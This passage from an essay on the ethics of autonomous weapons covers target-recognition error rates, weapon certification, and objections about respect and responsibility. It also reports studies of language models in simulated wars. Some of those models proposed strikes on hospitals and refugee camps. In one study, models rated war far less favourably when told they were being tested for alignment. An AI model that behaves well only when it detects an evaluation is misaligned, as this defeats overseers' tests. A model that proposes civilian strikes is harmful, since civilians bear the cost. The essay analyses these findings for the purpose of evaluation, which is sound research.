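fighters flagged = 0.95 × 20 = 19

civilians flagged = 0.05 × 980 = 49

Of the 68 people flagged, 49 are civilians, or 72 per cent. There are so many more civilians than fighters that a small percentage of the civilians outnumbers nearly all of the fighters. The same software would do far better at a front line where half the people are fighters:

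| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |

To bring the share in the town down to 5 per cent, the software could wrongly flag only 1 of the 980 civilians, or about 0.1 per cent.

The developer's claim could mean at least three things:

- The software flags fewer than 5 per cent of harmless people or objects. In the town, up to 72 per cent of those flagged could then be civilians.
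- Fewer than 5 per cent of the software's signals are false. If it flagged 20 people, at most one would then be a civilian.
- Fewer than 5 per cent of video frames contain a false signal. At 25 frames a second, there could still be about 75 such frames in every minute of video.

In Fakti.bg's report of the claim, the developer did not say which he meant. The phrase "during training" is another reason for caution, because a program often does better on the images it learned from than on new ones.

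A machine that is wrong about 72 per cent of the people it flags might still do better than soldiers. Suppose soldiers in the same town suspected 80 per cent of the fighters and 10 per cent of the civilians. That would be 16 fighters and 98 civilians, so 86 per cent of their suspects would be civilians. But soldiers don't shoot everyone they suspect. They can stop a man and ask what he is carrying, or follow him until he reaches his field. A fair test would compare the attacks that the machine and the soldiers make, not just the people they flag.

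### Language models in simulated wars

Some researchers have tested how machines choose targets, mostly using language models. Armies are interested in these models mainly for proposing plans to commanders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, all of which newer models have since replaced.

In each simulation, six invented countries faced an air war over 14 turns, and one language model played all six. On every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Half of these were strikes:

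- five on military targets, such as an airbase;
- five on "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and armies, such as a bridge or a power station;
- five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

The rest included diplomatic messages, cyber operations and shows of force. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

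He used two measures of legal risk: the average number of strikes per simulation on civilian targets, and the average number on dual-use targets. Strikes on civilian targets appear to violate distinction, while strikes on dual-use targets may be lawful but require careful judgements of proportionality.

To measure civilian harm, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected casualties, averaged from three real attacks of the past ten years. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210. He then calculated the average for all such strikes and the average for the worst strike in each simulation. He needed both because two sets of strikes can have similar averages even when one includes a far deadlier strike. For example, nine bridges and a hospital average 25.5 casualties per strike, while five ports and five railway stations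 average 24.5.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Expected casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected casualties per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

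All three models struck civilian targets and accepted more civilian harm as the war went on. The only difference in the number of civilian strikes too large to attribute to chance was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. Civilian strikes varied little by region, though two models hit more dual-use targets in some regions than in others.

The six countries could choose up to 252 actions in a simulation. If they had chosen at random, about 42 would have been strikes on civilian targets, so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided them. But the menu labelled these targets with words like "refugee camp" or "hospital", so none of the strikes came from misidentifying a target. A written rule like those in Arkin's governor would have blocked all of these strikes.

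The simulation shows that a model may propose bombing a hospital even when it has the correct description, which is good evidence against letting these three models plan attacks unchecked. It can't measure how often a weapon would hit a hospital, because a weapon has to recognise the building first, and a drone that can attack only tanks has no such menu of actions. Drinkall acknowledges that filling half of the menu with strikes may have encouraged aggression, and suggests comparing the models with people in future work. Without that comparison, we don't know whether officers playing the same game would have bombed less or more than the models.

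Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a test with known answers in *WARBENCH*. They took 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945, disguised the countries, and had experts in military law annotate each one. They discarded a situation if a model seemed to remember the historical event. They then measured how often each of nine models recommended something lawful where a legal limit applied.

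The leading commercial models largely kept within the law, but small models broke it at rates approaching 70 per cent. Small models matter here because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only a model that fits on its own computer. Armies might also compress models to make them fit, but storing the models' numbers less precisely made their decisions much worse. Having a model reason step by step before it answered reduced accidental violations. Li and colleagues built the legal tests around dilemmas such as human shields and protected buildings near military targets, so the 70 per cent figure may not apply to ordinary decisions.

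*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests 21 models with 519 prompts based on the American military's rules on the law of war, engagement and ethics. The models varied substantially in how well they followed these rules. A test like this mainly identifies models that don't know the law.

A more basic problem is that a model may behave differently because someone is testing it. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country and to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The scenarios covered all 32 combinations of five factors, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, each set to "low" or "high". Each model rated every combination ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values"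 added at the start.

That sentence lowered the average rating of willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.8 to almost 0. Without the sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 of them. This was mostly because success and public support had less effect on the ratings. The effect of civilian victims did not clearly increase overall.

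Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. Starting a war is a different decision from choosing a target, and few examiners would announce a test so bluntly. But if an army tested a weapon that used a language model, it would have to make sure the model couldn't tell the test from a real mission. Soldiers may also behave better when an officer is watching, whereas a small program that only recognises tanks can't detect that it is being tested. A model's good conduct in one test may not carry over to another situation, as *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, warns.

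### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

DARPA, the agency behind the research on medical triage, is also trying to develop a general test. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited companies to propose ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons. DARPA (2024) hired seven contractors to create and vary simulated situations, and the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

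The contractors start from five principles that the Department of Defense has adopted for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They have to turn these into things a computer can record, such as whether the weapon identified a person correctly, estimated the harm to bystanders and could break off an attack. The test situations then become harder as the enemy uses deception, civilians come closer or the rules of engagement change.

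DARPA also set targets for the tests. By the end of the second phase, a test should be able to assess 95 per cent of the situations it was designed for, and 95 per cent of its scores should stay the same when the situation changes slightly. But consistent scores can still be wrong. Someone has to decide what a good decision is, and DARPA's list of what to record includes the commander's intent and the rules of engagement as well as proportionality. If a test gives too much weight to the commander's intent, a machine could improve its score by obeying a bad commander.

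*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind. The work is probably a result of ASIMOV, although the paper does not name the programme. DARPA funded it, several of the researchers work for Kitware, one of the seven contractors, and the paper uses the same terms as ASIMOV. The researchers tested a simulated drone that searched for and marked targets such as a mobile radar. The 215 set-ups differed in how well hidden the targets were, how many civilians were nearby and how close they were.

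The drone recognised both targets and bystanders well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets near civilians when it should have held back, even in the easier set-ups. It would have scored well on a test that measured only whether it found its targets. Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be. The software was deliberately simple, so the result is more useful as a demonstration of the test than as evidence about better machines.

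The score can mislead anyone who reads it alone, though, because it can rise when a machine does worse. In one of their examples, a machine faces three tasks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. It passes all three and scores 30, the difficulty of the easiest task it passed. On its second attempt it fails that task but passes the other two, so its score rises to 50. The share of tasks passed, which is a separate figure, falls from 100 to about 67 per cent.

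### Certifying the weapon instead of controlling each attack

Many critics would rather keep a person in charge of every attack than rely on tests. Under one widely used definition of "meaningful human control", the person must understand the situation around the target, have time to think about it and be able to stop the attack quickly. Heller argues that people can't do this reliably. They may trust the machine too much or too little. When the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the ship's operators ignored information from their own system showing that the aircraft was climbing.

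Operators also can't watch a screen with full concentration for hours, and they make more mistakes when they suddenly have to switch from a dull task to a demanding one. Telling them that the machine can be wrong doesn't stop them from trusting it too much, and the more reliable it is, the more they trust it. Heller expects these problems to get worse as weapons become faster and attack in swarms.

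He therefore prefers M. L. Cummings's proposal for "meaningful human certification". Before the weapon is used, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. They do this in an office rather than under fire, so they have time to collect information, argue and notice their mistakes.

This is a good argument for careful testing, but the standard "at least as well as human soldiers" requires a comparison that the studies above don't make. Until someone makes it, an army can certify that a weapon passed certain tests, but not that it meets Heller's standard. Heller also doesn't show that an operator who can stop an attack makes a certified weapon worse. An army could settle this by testing the machine in the same staged encounters with and without an operator.

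Certification also depends on conditions staying the same. Suppose an army certifies the software from the earlier example at a front line where half the people are fighters, so that only 5 per cent of those it flags are civilians. The front then moves, and the army uses the same weapon in the town, where the figure is 72 per cent. The software recognises people as well as before, but the certificate no longer applies. A certificate would have to specify the conditions in which the weapon may operate, and someone would have to notice when they no longer held. If the front moves while the weapon is in the air, that person needs a way to call it back, which is one of the powers human control was meant to provide.

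Test results can also go out of date as the enemy adapts. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, notes that target-recognition software needs constant new data from the battlefield to stay accurate as enemies get better at evasion. If the enemy disguises tanks as lorries, engineers may retrain the software to find them, but it may then flag more real lorries driven by civilians. The old certificate no longer covers the retrained software, which needs a new test. If the enemy changes its disguises every month and a proper test takes three months, the army has to use either outdated or uncertified software.

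Finally, staying calm does not guarantee good values, since commanders can decide in advance how much civilian harm to permit. Drinkall cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, urban strikes with an expected civilian toll of 35 needed approval from as high as the US Secretary of Defense. According to the disputed account of the Lavender program, the Israeli army sharply raised its limit on civilian harm in attacks on junior militants once the war began.

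Testers could certify that a weapon estimates civilian deaths accurately and never exceeds its limit for each attack. If a commander then raised that limit from 0 to 20, the weapon would still work as certified, but 100 attacks could kill up to 2,000 civilians instead of none. The certificate could state the limit, so that raising it would require a new certificate from people outside the commander's control. The commander then couldn't raise the limit quietly, but a government that wanted it higher could still tell the certifiers to approve it.

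## Is a machine's killing wrong even if it chooses well?

Even if an army's tests were fair and showed that a machine picks its targets as well as the best soldier would, many critics would object to letting it kill. Philosophers call this kind of objection deontological, meaning that it counts against an act even if the act would have the best results. In the standard example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor for his organs, and most people think she must not do it.

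A machine that chooses its targets well is easiest to imagine where there are few civilians. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, among the best-known critics of autonomous weapons, accepts in *Robots and respect* (2016) that machines might become more reliable than people at recognising lawful targets among aircraft, tanks and ships. There would be hard cases even at sea, where a warship holed below the waterline, with its whole crew working to keep it afloat, may look the same on radar as one that is ready to fight. Sparrow's main objection, however, does not depend on machines making mistakes.

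### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who argued that morality can't be codified, have another objection that would apply even if it could be. They hold that a person who kills in war should do so for the right reasons, and that a machine has no reasons at all. Augustine and Thomas Aquinas also cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as his conduct. Under the just war tradition, a set of principles about when and how people may fight, a state that goes to war must still have the right intention.

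Two soldiers might each shoot an enemy machine-gunner, one to save his platoon and the other because he has always wanted to kill a foreigner and now can do so legally. Most people would think worse of the second man, even though the result is the same. A machine in their place would have neither motive. On the usual philosophical accounts, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. Even an excellent explanation from a language model of why it should hold fire doesn't show that the model cares about those reasons.

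Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom had helped devise the objection, admit in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020) that it "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. Anyone who cared about motives would have to welcome the machines if most soldiers killed out of hatred, but if most kill to protect their comrades, replacing them would remove more good motives than bad ones. So the objection depends partly on what soldiers are actually like, which is where Arkin's argument began.

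Training the machine on good soldiers' choices would not give it their reasons. Even if a machine trained on officers like Colonel Campbell held fire whenever they would, the training would only have matched its choices to theirs. If one officer held fire out of pity and another because he feared a court martial, both decisions would have the same label in the training data.

A machine trained by inverse reinforcement learning still wouldn't care about civilian lives, though the method looks more promising because it infers what the officers valued. The machine at the bridge would include civilian lives in its calculation, with *w* set at 2, but it would only be multiplying one number by another, and it would do the same arithmetic if *c* stood for broken windows. Skerker and colleagues give the example of a little boy who doesn't hit his brother because he is afraid of what will happen to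 himself if he does. We might praise the boy for obedience, but not for moral maturity, and the machine doesn't feel even the fear that makes him obey.

A defender could reply that the reasons don't have to be inside the machine. When an executor carries out a dead woman's will, her reasons determine who gets the house, and perhaps good soldiers' reasons could take effect through a machine in the same way. But the woman named her heirs, whereas no soldier in the training data ever considered the man the machine is about to shoot. A machine that follows the majority also combines the choices of soldiers who agreed for different reasons, some of whom may have held fire only to save ammunition. It therefore reproduces their choices but preserves at most a little of why they made them.

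The people who trained the machine and sent it out still have reasons. Whether their reasons are enough depends on whether those people are the ones who kill.

### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow starts from "War and Massacre", a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel argued that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him as a person and express an attitude to him, not just to the situation. This rule allows a soldier to shoot a man who is shooting at him, because the soldier is responding to something the man is doing. Starving the man's village to make him surrender would break the rule, because it uses the villagers to put pressure on him.

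So even enemies trying to kill each other can relate to each other as persons. Sparrow argues that this relationship seems to be missing when an autonomous weapon selects its target, because in an important sense nobody decides whether the particular person targeted should live or die.

He admits that this treats the robot as the killer. We could equally think of it as a tool an officer uses to kill, in which case the relationship is between the officer and the person killed. The officer doesn't know whom the robot will attack, but an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is unlikely to know who is there either, and a landmine kills anyone who sets it off. If respect is possible with these weapons, it's hard to see why it wouldn't be possible with a robot. Sparrow adds that the comparison might make people more uncomfortable about mines and missiles. He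 also thinks that advocates who praise the machines for making complex decisions by themselves can't easily call them mere tools. But he concedes that at least some of the weapons under development probably have no agency.

He therefore turns to a weaker argument, that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though the dead man feels no pain, and societies differ about what counts as mutilation. A public opinion survey found strong hostility to letting robots kill people. Sparrow takes this to mean that most people already think sending a robot to kill someone treats him "like vermin". If so, an officer who launches the robot does have a disrespectful relationship with his victims.

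He can also use this argument to answer people who say that a missile kills in the same way whether a robot or a crewed helicopter fires it. If the robot is the officer's means of killing, we have to judge the robot as well as the missile.

Skerker and colleagues are not convinced, because the weapons that people usually regard as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, and an autonomous weapon need not. A machine that never mistook a surrendering man for a fighter might even show him more respect than a frightened soldier would. They also doubt how much the survey proves, since some respondents may have disliked killer robots because they expected them to malfunction. Their hostility would then be weak evidence against a machine that chose well.

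Conventions can change, too. If people got used to these weapons, as they have to cruise missiles, this form of the objection would no longer apply. Sparrow acknowledges that relying on convention makes the case against the weapons much weaker than critics might like, but he thinks the case is strong enough to support a treaty. That seems right as long as the revulsion is widespread and really concerns respect. The objection wouldn't persuade someone who doesn't already feel that revulsion.

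### Deciding afresh each time

Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, wrote in a passage that Heller quotes that a machine, "bloodless and without morality or mortality", can't do justice to the gravity of using force, even if it is more accurate than a person. He argued that a human being should "decide afresh" each time whether to use force, or killing becomes a mechanical process. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer similarly object that the machine reduces its victim to a data point.

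By comparison, a table of criminal sentences might match what the best judges would decide, but a defendant could still want somebody to consider his case. Peter Asaro, whom Skerker and colleagues cite, similarly regards due process as a right to question whether a rule should apply in one's own circumstances, and to appeal to a human being who can understand the answer. But this right fits war poorly, because a sniper doesn't give his target a hearing, and the target can at most hope that the sniper will think about him.

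Heller replies that when an autonomous weapon kills, people have already made the decision. The machine applies a rule such as "if the camera image matches a picture in the database with a probability above 95 per cent, fire; otherwise, keep searching". People chose the pictures and the rule, and someone switched the weapon on. Saying that the machine decides in their place treats it as a kind of person.

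He adds that soldiers have long used weapons without choosing each target. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can seek out any submarine within its range. The CAPTOR, an American mine from the Cold War, lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. In "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers shoot at a suspected hiding place to make the enemy move or shoot back. In barrage fire, they fill an area with fire instead of aiming at anyone in particular.

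Soldiers don't always give killing the thought that Heyns wanted either, because in a firefight most of them are trying to survive. Killing from a distance may also trouble people less afterwards. Heller cites studies in which drone operators had far lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than soldiers in close combat, though this may be partly because the operators were in no danger. The victim usually can't tell whether a person or a machine launched the missile, and if he could, he might prefer the machine. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests that being killed by a person can bring extra anguish, because the killer could take pity on you and doesn't.

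Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that setting rules in advance for a system whose exact attacks nobody can foresee is not the same as deciding to kill in the moment. They say critics need only believe that the machine takes over a role that used to depend on human judgement, not that it decides as a person would. They also reject the comparison with the CAPTOR and the Mark 46, because the weapons that worry critics use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of features and act with much more autonomy. A soldier conducting reconnaissance by fire may not know whom he is shooting at, but he understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it.

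It helps to set out what people decide with each weapon and what they leave open:

| Weapon | What people decide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery barrage | Where and when the shells land | Who is there |
| Landmine | Where it lies and how much pressure sets it off | Who steps on it, and when |
| CAPTOR mine | Where it lies and which sounds trigger it | Which submarine comes, and when |
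| Autonomous weapon that has learned from examples | Where and when it searches, its examples and its target category | Whom or what it attacks, and partly which features it responds to |

The last entry is a real difference. A gunner may know nothing about the people under his shells, but he knows what the shells will do, whereas nobody can say exactly what a trained program will treat as a sign that someone is a fighter. So Schwarz and Renic are right about weapons that select people by many subtle signs. A drone that recognises only tanks is much closer to the CAPTOR, and Heller's comparison holds for it.

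But this difference concerns control, and Heyns was concerned with dignity. If the wrong is killing someone without having considered him, a barrage is at least as bad, because a shell can't distinguish a soldier from the child next to him. Someone who shares Heyns's view can accept this and condemn barrages too, but then he is objecting to much of modern war.

Keeping a person in the decision might not satisfy Heyns either. Schwarz and Renic describe American targeting software with which a person can approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. The person makes a fresh decision each time, but hardly with the care that a decision to kill deserves. Heyns's principle makes sense only if it requires real deliberation, and that requirement would also rule out much killing in which no machine selects the target.

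### What combatants owe one another

Skerker and colleagues look for a wrong that artillery does not share. They find it in an implicit contract between soldiers on opposite sides:

1. People normally have a right that others not try to kill them.
2. By enlisting, a soldier gives up this right towards enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and they give up the same right towards him.
3. One can give up such a right only to someone who is capable of having duties, which requires an understanding of what a human life is worth.
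4. A machine has no such understanding.
5. So soldiers have not given up their right to a machine, and an officer who sends one to kill them wrongs them.

This contract is a model of what soldiers accept when they take on the role, not a document that anyone signs. It assumes that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill, which other philosophers dispute.

The fifth step relies on the idea that people can't always pass on a permission they've been given. A client who lets her accountant read her financial papers hasn't agreed to let him send them to another firm. A business executive can't hand over a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. Skerker and colleagues argue that an army would likewise wrong its enemies by sending trained dogs or children to kill them, even if the dogs or children attacked only lawful targets.

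They say that understanding what a life means to the person living it requires having a life that matters to oneself, with plans that can fail and a death to fear. Even a sociopath knows what his own life is worth to him, but a machine has no such life to reason from. On their account, a machine that perfectly mimics the right choices therefore still wrongs its target. If an officer and a machine both determine that an attack may kill three civilians, and carry it out in the same way, they have not performed the same action. Better training data would only improve the mimicry.

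This does separate autonomous weapons from older ones. A soldier with a rifle chooses the target himself. A missile officer in a submarine never sees his victims, but he can think about what he is doing to them, and he knows that he and his people could die in the same way.

A reviewer of Skerker and colleagues' paper posed a dilemma. If the machine is simple, it is a tool, and the officer is the one who kills. If it is good enough to apply the rules of war, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could give up their right to it after all. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple machines but dispute the one about sophisticated machines. They reply that some people break the rules of war because they mistake a camera for a gun, some because they react too late, and others because they weigh the facts badly even when they know them all. A machine could therefore do better than soldiers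 overall by seeing well and reacting quickly, without being any good at moral judgement.

The reply works, but accepting the point about simple machines has an awkward consequence. A soldier who dies in a minefield has apparently suffered no breach of contract, since a mine is only a tool. But if engineers gradually improve the mine until it can recognise a wounded man and leave him alone, at some point it stops being a tool. Using it then wrongs enemy soldiers, even though they are safer than before and many would rather face it than the original mine.

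Soldiers might also accept different terms. The contract is supposed to benefit both sides, which is why it forbids unnecessary suffering. A soldier who thinks he may one day be wounded has a good reason to let enemy officers use a machine that reliably spares the wounded. He would be giving up a right to the officer and not to the machine, just as a patient can permit a surgeon to use a laser that steers itself. Skerker and colleagues answer that the officer can't count as targeting people the machine selects. But a client can agree beforehand that her accountant may consult another firm, and they don't show why soldiers couldn't make a similar agreement.

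They aim only to explain the horror that many people feel at the idea of a robot hunting them, and they leave open whether the benefits of the weapons could outweigh the wrong. One of the three admits that he is no more averse to death by robot than to death by terrorist.

### Would these objections cost civilian lives?

Heller's most serious complaint is that deontological objections would forbid autonomous weapons even if they spared civilians. Some critics accept that consequence. Daniele Amoroso and colleagues say that no future improvement in the machines could override the demands of human dignity.

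In a hypothetical attack on a group of fighters in a village, 10 civilians will probably die if the army sends soldiers, compared with 1 if it sends a machine. A critic who refuses the machine on principle accepts nine more civilian deaths. This refusal is especially odd if his principle concerns respect for enemy soldiers, because more villagers die so that the fighters can be respected.

Most versions of the objections don't have to be absolute. Heller quotes a passage in which Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say that if the machines were expected to reduce civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, this "might very well override" the machines' lack of right reasons. The objection is then weighed against other considerations, and how much it matters depends on the alternative. If an army could send its best soldiers instead of an equally good machine, the machine would spare no additional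 civilians, and even a minor objection might be enough to reject it. But the machine would keep those soldiers out of danger, and few armies can fill their ranks with soldiers that good. Compared with ordinary soldiers, the machine might save many civilians.

Sparrow objects to this way of counting. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three, because his duty is not to kill any civilians negligently. This is true of the soldier, but it is less clear that it helps a commander, who has to send someone or something and knows that every option will involve some errors.

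One could also ask civilians which they would prefer. The scholar Brian Williams has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, because the army was much more destructive. Sparrow replies that an attacker who offers civilians a choice between his machines and his soldiers has coerced them, so their answer can't justify what he does. It certainly can't justify the war, but if the attack is going to happen anyway, it would be strange to ignore their preference out of concern for their rights.

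Schwarz and Renic object that Heller assumes someone could measure these harms and benefits. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing between real weapons, since nobody has made the fair comparison the choice requires. But the objection doesn't settle whether a machine's killing is wrong in principle, because a critic who would accept the machine once the figures were reliable doesn't think its killing is always wrong.

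### The responsibility gap

The best soldiers sometimes make mistakes, and so would a machine that was only as good as they are. In a 2007 paper called "Killer Robots", Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly take the blame. Skerker and colleagues set out his argument in roughly these steps:

1. It is wrong to wage war unless we can fairly hold someone responsible for the enemy deaths we cause.
2. We can't fairly hold the programmer or the commander responsible for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes.
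3. We can't hold the machine responsible either.
4. There is nobody else.
5. So it is wrong to wage war with autonomous weapons.

Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap. It can arise only if a machine is so independent that its choices can't be attributed to the people behind it, but not independent enough to be held responsible for them itself. Nine years later, Sparrow wrote that the argument had been controversial. He suspected that it relied on a stricter idea of autonomy than some of the weapons then under development would meet.

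Kevin Schieman doubted that machines could follow the law, but he rejects the second step. In *The Soldier's Share*, he discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and shot her parents and six-year-old sister. Green needed a waiver to enlist because of his criminal record. Before the murders, he told his battalion commander, a chaplain and a psychiatrist that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a form that asked about his interests, he wrote "None other than killing Iraqis".

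Green was fully to blame for what he did, but his superiors were also to blame for leaving him armed among civilians after so many warnings. Schieman thinks that a commander is in a similar position with a machine that is capable but has no moral sense. The commander has to find out what he can't trust it to do, and then restrict where, when and against what he uses it. Likewise, whatever the CAPTOR's error rate, the US Navy had a duty to put it where it would endanger few civilian ships.

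The law offers some support. After the Second World War, the Allies executed the Japanese general Yamashita for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. The standard named after him holds commanders responsible for crimes they knew or should have known about.

Schieman admits that this may sometimes be unfair to commanders, and adds "so much the worse for fairness". That dismisses fairness too quickly, because a responsibility gap is a case in which nobody can *fairly* be blamed. But blaming the commander needn't be unfair. A man who lets a tiger loose in a park can't complain that he couldn't have known whom it would attack. A commander who uses a weapon he knows is unpredictable takes a similar risk with other people's lives. It would be harder to blame him if the machine had passed every reasonable test and then failed in a way no competent person could have foreseen.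 The state could still compensate the victims' families, since compensation doesn't require guilt.

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, judges how much blame each person deserves by asking whether they had a duty to take care, whether they knew or should have known what might happen, and whether their actions helped to cause it. A programmer who worked carefully has a little responsibility, while the soldier who presses the launch button has hardly any, since he has no influence on what the machine then does. The senior commanders who decide to use the weapon and the politicians who allow it bear the most responsibility. Blaming the commanders does not reduce the blame the politicians deserve.

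Schieman and Bellaby agree that people remain responsible, but Bellaby counts this against the weapons. Generals and ministers would have to accept being punished as though they had done the killing themselves, for particular decisions they could neither control nor predict. He considers whether a machine with real moral autonomy could take the blame instead. It would have to be able to question everything its makers had told it, including whose lives matter. It might conclude that killing its owners would do the least harm, so no army would want it.

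### Responsibility for thousands of recorded choices

A machine that has learned from soldiers makes blame harder to trace. Suppose its training data come from 10,000 soldiers, most of whom were too quick to fire at young men from one ethnic group when they rode motorbikes. The machine learns to do the same and kills a courier. A soldier who shot the courier out of prejudice would be to blame, even if his officers could not have known he was prejudiced.

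The 10,000 soldiers would be hard to blame for this death. By Bellaby's three questions, each soldier may be guilty of his own wrongful shots, but he knew nothing about the courier and may not have known that anyone would use his decisions to train a weapon. He also made no difference, because the machine would have behaved the same way without his decisions. Soldiers who knew how the army would use their decisions would be a little more to blame, especially if they deliberately attacked civilians.

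Most of the blame therefore moves to the people who chose the records, had the machine follow the majority and approved it for use. If they knew that the prejudice was common and did nothing, they resemble the superiors who ignored the warnings about Green. If they looked for it as carefully as anyone could and still missed it, nobody may be to blame for the courier's death, even though it resulted from a moral failing and not an innocent mistake. Learning from soldiers can thus create a responsibility gap where a human killer would have left none. The more thoroughly we expect armies to examine their training data, the smaller that gap will be.

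Bellaby fears that people will escape blame they deserve. Because a learning machine works out its own responses, it appears to have made the decision, which creates the illusion that the people behind it are not responsible. Training can also embed a community's prejudices in the machine and make them look neutral. He offers no experiment to show how strong the illusion is, but the temptation to blame the machine is easy to understand, and it resembles the "agency laundering" that Schwarz describes.

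An officer could also use the soldiers' recorded choices as an excuse, saying that the machine had only done what most experienced soldiers would have done. This would be no defence, since a general who polls his troops before ordering an attack has still ordered it. Before the weapon leaves the base, an army could name the people who will answer for its training data. That would make the excuse harder to use, and the courier's family would know whom to accuse.

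## Can killing in war be ethical at all?

Somebody has to answer for the courier's death because the courier was a civilian. If the machine had killed an enemy soldier instead, most people would blame no one. That view assumes that soldiers may kill one another in war, which some philosophers dispute. Koch argues in *Is There a Right to Use Military Force* that whether anyone may use autonomous weapons depends on whether they may use military force at all.

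In *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes two groups who find the idea of a just war laughable. Realists deny that morality applies once war begins, while pacifists think morality always applies and could never permit the horrors of war. Just war theorists try to justify some wars and to limit how people fight them. Few philosophers are realists, so the serious disagreements are among just war theorists and between them and pacifists.

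### When may a person kill an attacker?

Suppose a man with an axe runs at a shopkeeper who has done nothing to him, and she can stop him only by shooting him. Most people think she may. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, lists four conditions of justified self-defence on which philosophers generally agree:

- The defender faces an unjustified threat.
- There is some reason to prefer her interests to the attacker's.
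- Her force is proportionate, which means that the threat is serious enough to justify that much force.
- Her force is necessary to avert the threat.

If the man only wanted to steal an apple, shooting him would be disproportionate, even if nothing else would stop him. If he wanted to kill her but she could stop him by locking the door, shooting him would be unnecessary.

When she may shoot the man, the usual explanation is that he is liable to be killed, meaning that through his own conduct he has lost the right not to be killed in defence of his victim or others. Being liable to be killed is different from deserving to die. If he drops the axe and sits down, she may not shoot him as punishment for what he tried to do.

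Philosophers disagree about what conduct makes someone liable to be killed. One answer is posing a threat. In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, Jeff McMahan (2004) argues against this answer with a science-fiction example. A villain kidnaps a sleeping woman and implants a device in her brain that forces her to hunt you until you are dead. He then has an accident that leaves him dependent on a respirator and unable to call her off. You can escape only in his car, which needs the battery that powers the respirator. You can shoot the woman, kill the villain by taking the battery, or let yourself be killed.

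McMahan thinks that if you kill one of them, it should be the villain, who no longer threatens anyone but is responsible for someone having to die. He thinks you may not kill the woman even if that is your only way to survive, because she is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander. He admits that this goes against common sense, and one can agree with him about the villain without agreeing about the woman.

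For McMahan, a person becomes liable by being morally responsible for an unjustified threat, even if he isn't to blame for it. A careful driver whose car goes out of control is responsible for the danger to a pedestrian, because she chose to do something she knew carried a risk.

But blame does affect how much force the defender may use. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, illustrates McMahan's view with a man trying to take a precious vase. The owner can break a bottle over his head, which will certainly work. She can tackle him, which will also work and hurt him less, but will bruise her. Or she can kick him in the shins, which may fail. If he is a thief who knows what he is doing, she may use the bottle. If he is responsible but not to blame, she should either kick him and risk losing the vase or tackle him and accept the bruise. How much force is necessary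 therefore depends on how much risk the defender ought to bear, and a machine can bear risks that a person cannot.

### Walzer's equal right to kill

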